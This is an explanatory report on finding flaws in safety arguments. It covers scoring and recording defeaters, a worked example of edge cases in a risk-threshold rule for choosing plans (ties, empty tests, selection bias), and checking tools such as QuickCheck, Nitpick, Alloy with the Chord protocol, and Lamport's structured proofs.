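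Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score the "what" and "why" parts, and report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 out of 1. This average appears to count a match with either reviewer as correct. When compared with each reviewer separately, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

Matching either reviewer was easy on this test. The reviewers had disagreed about at least one part of most of the 92 defeaters, and neither had given any of them a 0 for "what" or "why". Whenever they disagreed on one of these parts, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, so a program that always answered 2 would match one of them. The trained program answered 2 in 169 of 184 cases, so it may have learned little more than that high scores are common. Even a perfect score would show only that a defeater was well explained, not that the safety case had the flaw.

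Once reviewers have a defeater, they also need to record how they dealt with it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for such a record, including who found the defeater, where it applies, the reasons for accepting or dismissing it, and the risk that remains. In one example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that the wind may be stronger or more turbulent higher up. The card would have to state the conditions in which the defeater applies, so a later reader could tell whether a new flight plan reopened the question. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested whether they help reviewers find or resolve more faults.

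### How many of the faults are edge cases?

None of these studies measured ties, boundary cases or empty sets separately. METR sorts issues by severity and by whether they concern reasoning or information. The defeater scores measure how well a defeater explains a flaw but don't classify the flaw. Two of the 16 criteria for defeater cards mention boundaries, but only to record where a defeater or its remedy applies.

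METR's original May review lists nine issues, five significant and four minor. Three of the significant issues are edge-case faults: the answer that covers everything below 50 percent, the missing response, and the failure to consider partial automation. Most of the other six concern the quality of the survey, such as its small size and leading wording. One review of one argument can't establish a general rate, and someone else might sort the issues differently.

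A better estimate would need a test like *FLAWS*. Researchers could take sound safety cases, add edge-case flaws (ties, undefined thresholds and empty sets) to some and weak evidence to others, and compare how many of each kind reviewers find.

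## A worked stress test of a short safety argument

Suppose a system tests its plans in simulation before choosing one. Its designers argue, "The system runs the highest-scoring plan among those with estimated risk below 1 percent, so no plan it runs has a risk of 1 percent or more." Risk means the probability that one run of the plan causes an accident, and the system estimates it by dividing the number of failures by the number of trials.

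To write the argument with explicit quantifiers, let r(x) be the true risk of plan x, e(x) its estimated risk and s(x) its score.

- Premise: the system runs a plan x with e(x) < 0.01, and s(x) ≥ s(y) for every plan y with e(y) < 0.01.
- Conclusion: for every plan x that the system runs, r(x) < 0.01.

The premise is about e and the conclusion is about r, so the designers need a further claim that every plan with e(x) < 0.01 also has r(x) < 0.01. The next step is to mark every comparison, division, condition, maximum and use of "every", and to test each one at its edge cases.

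| Part of the argument | Edge to try | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: "below 1 percent" | 3 failures in 300 trials | A margin between the limit and the pass mark |
| Division: failures by trials | No trials | A minimum number of trials |
| Condition: "among those" | No plan passes | A stated default, tested like any other plan |
| Maximum: "highest-scoring" | Two plans tie on score | A tie-breaking rule that prefers lower risk |
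| Every: "no plan it runs" | A search through many plans | More trials, a fresh test of the winner, or a weaker conclusion |

### Trying the edges

Three failures in 300 trials give an estimate of exactly 1 percent, so the plan fails the test. If a programmer types ≤ instead of <, it passes. Such ties are not rare, because failures come in whole numbers. A plan with a true risk of 1 percent has exactly 3 failures in 300 trials about 23 percent of the time. It passes the correct test, with 2 or fewer failures, about 42 percent of the time, and the mistyped one about 65 percent of the time. Even the correct test is weak, so the designers can add a margin by keeping the limit at 1 percent but accepting only plans that complete 300 trials without a failure. A plan with a risk of 1 percent then passes about 4.9 percent of the time.

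A plan with no trials has an estimated risk of 0/0, which different software handles differently. Standard floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number"), and both NaN < 0.01 and NaN ≥ 0.01 are false. A program that accepts plans when e < 0.01 therefore rejects the untested plan, while a program that rejects plans when e ≥ 0.01 accepts it. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so either program would accept the plan there. The designers can avoid the division by accepting a plan only when 100 × failures < trials, which is false when both numbers are zero. But a plan with a single successful trial still passes, and a plan with a 50 percent risk succeeds in its first trial half the time. Requiring at least 299 trials with no failures prevents plans from passing with no trials or only one. That is the smallest number of trials for which a plan with a 1 percent risk passes less than 5 percent of the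 time.

If no plan passes, "every plan that passed is safe" is vacuously true, but the system still has to do something. Suppose its default is to stop the vehicle it controls, and stopping has an average risk of 0.2 percent across all situations. The default runs only when every other plan has failed, and these may be the situations where stopping is dangerous, such as on a level crossing. If the risk there is 5 percent, the argument's conclusion is false. The designers need to name the default and test it in the situations where it would run.

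The tie on score is harmless. If plans A and B both score 80, with true risks of 0.2 and 0.9 percent, the conclusion holds whichever one runs. The tie matters only if the designers want to claim more, for example that the system takes no avoidable risk. Breaking ties in favor of the plan with the lower estimated risk would help, but only when the scores are exactly equal. The system could instead collect all the passing plans within half a point of the top score and run the one with the lowest estimated risk.

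There may also be no highest score, just as there was no smallest amount of monitoring that kept risk below 1 percent. This happens if each plan is a speed, score and estimated risk both rise smoothly with speed, and the estimate reaches 1 percent at 10 metres per second. Allowing an estimate of exactly 1 percent ensures there is a highest score, but the system will then always choose 10 metres per second, where any underestimate puts the true risk over the limit.

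### How a search favours underestimated risks

Suppose a search proposes 50 cautious plans with a true risk of 0.1 percent and 50 bold plans with a true risk of 2 percent, and every bold plan scores higher than every cautious one. The system tests each plan in 300 independent trials and, under the original rule, passes any plan with 2 failures or fewer. A bold plan passes only 6 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 percent. Because any bold plan that passes outscores all the cautious ones, the system usually runs a plan with twice the permitted risk.

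Each estimate is right on average, and the bias comes from selecting plans by their estimates. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse, a term from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tests an AI safety proposal much like the threshold rule, which rejects actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high. At the proposal's less cautious settings, the estimates were often too high for mildly risky actions but usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent.

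Adding a safety margin based on random tests may not help. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The decision is safe if u + v is at most 1, but a poor model ignores u and only requires v to be at most 1. A margin of 0.9 tightens this to v ≤ 0.1 and covers the model's error at 90 percent of random points. An optimiser maximising both numbers then picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is unsafe. A margin of 0.99 covers 99 percent of random points, but the optimiser then picks u = 1 and v = 0.01, which is still unsafe.

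In experiments by Thind and colleagues, which included designing water networks and running a chemical reactor, a margin that covered about 90 percent of random inputs covered as few as 17 percent of the decisions an optimiser returned. When the learned safety limit is what stops the optimiser, its choice lies exactly on the edge of the permitted region. Random test points land there with probability zero, so reweighting them can't correct the error. The researchers instead set the margin using a sample of the optimiser's decisions. None of the certified margins they checked on new problems exceeded its target violation rate.

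For the plan search, the designers can require more trials. If each plan with a risk of 1 percent or more has at most a 0.05 percent chance of passing, the chance that any of 100 such plans passes is at most 5 percent. To meet this limit, the test must require 757 trials without a failure. For 10,000 plans it must require 1,215, since the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) proves guarantees with the same kind of growth for choosing among medical treatments or maintenance schedules. The stricter test also rejects good plans. A plan with a risk of 0.1 percent passes the 757-trial test only 47 percent of the time.

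A repair that needs fewer trials is to give only the winning plan 299 fresh trials and run the default if the plan fails any of them. Because these trials happen after the search, luck in them can't have affected which plan won. But if the designers respond to a failure by testing the runner-up, and then the next plan, they are searching again and need more trials.

With the stricter test, the repaired argument might read: "The search submits at most 100 plans. The system accepts a plan only after 757 independent trials without a failure, in conditions like those of actual use. It runs the highest-scoring accepted plan or, if there is none, a default that has passed the same test. There is at least a 95 percent chance that no plan it runs has a risk of 1 percent or more."

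This version also has an edge-case error. Counting the default, there are 101 plans, so the bound on the chance of a mistake is 5.01 percent instead of 5 percent. One more trial per plan brings it back under 5 percent. A bigger gap is that "no plan it runs" has no time limit. If the search submits 100 new plans every day for a year, each plan needs 1,344 trials for the same guarantee to cover the whole year.

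### Random testing and counterexample finders

Software can look for many of these cases automatically. *QuickCheck*, by Claessen and Hughes, introduced a tool for random testing of programs written in Haskell. The user writes a property that should always hold, such as "no accepted plan failed in 1 percent or more of its trials", and the tool checks it on random inputs.

Random tests can miss a mistake such as typing ≤ instead of <. If the tester draws the number of trials evenly from 0 to 1,000 and the number of failures evenly from 0 to the number of trials, only about one test in 34,000 will hit a nonzero tie such as 3 in 300. QuickCheck lets users write their own generators, so a user who suspects a mistake at the threshold can produce such ties on purpose.

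Thinking of properties to test takes time, and AI can do some of this work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that read 100 Python packages, worked out what the code was supposed to do, and wrote and ran random tests. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56 percent valid, which implies about $10 per real bug. One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where rounding errors made a function return negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values. The agent couldn't always tell a bug from a deliberate choice. It reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended because the function also supports another calendar.

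A counterexample finder takes a logical statement as input, so it doesn't need runnable code. Blanchette and Nipkow's *Nitpick* describes one for the proof assistant Isabelle. Nitpick assumes only a few objects of each kind exist and turns every unknown fact about them into a yes-or-no variable. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, to look for a case where the statement is false. If there is none, it tries again with more objects. To refute "every plan that passes is safe", it needs only one object, a plan that passes and isn't safe.

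Blanchette and Nipkow compared Nitpick with Isabelle's random tester, Quickcheck, on theorems they had altered, most of which had become false. Each tool had 10 seconds per statement. Of 200 altered statements about sets, Nitpick refuted 151 and Quickcheck 17, largely because Quickcheck could run only 25 of them as programs. Nitpick did worse on real arithmetic. In a theory about Maclaurin series, it refuted 26 statements for certain, while Quickcheck refuted 43.

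Nitpick also found a flaw in a model of hotel key cards with one room and two guests. Each new card resets the lock the first time it opens the door, which cancels the previous guest's card. In the model, a room counted as safe once its current owner had entered it while it was empty. In the counterexample, Ann checks in but doesn't go to the room. Bob checks in to the same room, and then Ann checks in again. She opens the door with her first card, so the lock now accepts Bob's card, and he can walk in even though the room counts as safe. The fix is to count the room as safe only if the owner entered with the newest card.

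### Chord's two-member ring

Chord, published in 2001, is a method for computers in a network to find one another without a central server. The computers form a ring ordered by ID number. Each keeps a pointer to the next member and at least one backup pointer to a member further along. Computers can join or fail at any time, and the rest are supposed to repair the ring. The original paper claimed "provable correctness", but Zave (2010), in *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy*, points out that the only proof did not cover computers failing.

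Zave's *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012) describes the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy, a modelling language with an analyser that checks every case up to a chosen size. Chord's designers had listed properties that should always hold, and Zave formalised these as seven properties. In the 2001 version of the protocol, each of them could fail. One counterexample starts with two members, numbered 25 and 60.

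1. Each member points to the other. The next member after that is itself, so each is its own backup.
2. Members 31 and 19 join, one in each gap. Member 25 now points to 31 and member 60 to 19, but their backups haven't been updated.
3. Both new members fail. Members 25 and 60 switch to their backups and now point to themselves.

The network has become two rings of one member each, and Chord has no way to reunite them. The same sequence splits a ring of four into two rings of two and puts a ring of three in the wrong order.

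The analyser couldn't find these failures alone, because a typical one took about 20 events and the analyser could only search sequences of fewer than five. Zave used it to find single events that broke a proposed rule, then worked backwards by hand to see whether a real network could reach that point. The analyser then checked the complete sequence.

The repaired version in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) also changed how a network starts. The original started with one member, so the first computers to join listed that member in every entry, and a single failure could cut them off from each other. If each list has r entries, the network needs at least r + 1 members for the entries to be different. *It Takes a Village* (2025) notes that the rule Zave's new proof relies on doesn't resemble the properties the designers had claimed. *How to Make Chord Correct* (Zave, 2015) reports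 that checking the original claims was not difficult, but that repairing the design and proving it correct was.

A public review printed with the 2012 paper questioned how much the errors mattered in practice, since working systems may have other ways to recover from a broken ring. Zave later answered that some published implementations still had the flaws and that users had reported that Chord networks were unreliable.

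### When small cases are enough

Alloy's users rely on the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most errors show up in some small case. This is a generalisation from experience that nobody can prove. Zave's work on Chord supports it but also shows the danger of stopping too soon. With lists of two entries, going from five computers to six revealed many new counterexamples to the draft repair, while going to seven or more revealed no new ones. Zave checked up to nine and wrote a separate proof for networks of any size.

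The hypothesis fails when an error occurs only at a large limit. A buffer with room for 10,000 entries may work until it is full, and the Therac-25's counter caused trouble on only one pass in 256. Testers can often shrink the limit, for example by giving the counter two bits so that it returns to zero every four passes. The risk threshold has the same problem. With a threshold of 1 percent, the smallest nonzero tie is 1 failure in 100 trials, so a search that stops at 20 trials misses it. If testers raise the threshold to 50 percent, the smallest nonzero tie is 1 failure in 2 trials.

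An error can also look less serious in a small model than it is. The original rule lets a single bold plan through 6 percent of the time, which a designer might accept, but with 50 bold plans the system nearly always runs one. Alloy could show that a bold plan can pass, but not how likely that is.

### Structured proofs

*How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) recommends a way of writing proofs that exposes many gaps without any software. The writer numbers every step, gives a reason for each one, and ends by stating what the proof was meant to show. If a reason isn't obvious, the writer expands it into further numbered steps.

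Lamport's example is a textbook proof that a function with a positive slope throughout an interval is increasing. The proof begins, "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b." The book allows an interval to be empty or to contain a single point, so there may be no such a and b. Lamport replies that it is enough to assume two such points and prove that the function is higher at b, because if there are none, there is nothing to prove. Lamport warns that an omission like forgetting that a set may be empty is trivial in a theorem but can be a serious bug in an algorithm.

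The original threshold argument looks like this in Lamport's style:

1. It is enough to take any plan x that the system runs and prove that r(x) < 0.01. *Reason: this is what the conclusion means.*
2. e(x) < 0.01. *Reason: the system runs only plans that pass the test.*
3. r(x) < 0.01. *Reason: none given.*
4. No plan that the system runs has a risk of 1 percent or more. *Reason: steps 1 and 3.*

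The reason for step 2 is false when the default runs, and step 3 is the missing claim about the estimates.

Lamport's version of the textbook proof is about 40 percent longer than the original. The method also demands care. Lamport used it to find an error in a published proof of a theorem about the sizes of sets. A mathematician who looked for the same error wrote out a structured proof by hand and missed it. The mathematician found it only after hours of work, while typing up the proof for Lamport to read.

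### Which check to use first

The quantifiers and the structured proof should come first, because they take only a few hours for a short argument and every later check needs a clear statement. An AI reviewer is a sensible second step, especially if the designers ask it for counterexamples with explicit numbers, which are quick to check.

If the rule already exists as code, random tests are also cheap, costing about $10 per real bug in the study by Maaz and colleagues. An Alloy model takes more work and is most useful when the outcome depends on the order of events, as in the Chord and hotel examples.

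A proof assistant should usually come last because it takes the most effort. Blanchette and Nipkow cite anecdotal evidence that most statements first given to one are false, usually because of a typing error or a missing assumption. A counterexample finder can catch many of these false statements in seconds. In the threshold example, the calculation from 758 trials to 95 percent confidence is a good candidate for a formal proof, but the designers would need other kinds of evidence that the simulated trials resemble real use.

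Designers can ignore an edge case if the conclusion holds either way, as with the tie at 80, or if the system makes the case impossible, for example by refusing to score an untested plan. Low probability justifies ignoring a case only if it holds for the inputs the system will receive. A plan that passes by luck one time in a thousand is a minor problem if it is the only candidate, but not if a search tries 10,000 like it.

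Designers should record each edge case they leave unfixed as a defeater in the safety case, along with the reason it does no harm, because a later change may make that reason false. The tie at 80 is harmless only while both plans have to pass the same test. If a new version lets familiar plans skip the test, how the system breaks the tie could decide whether an untested plan runs.
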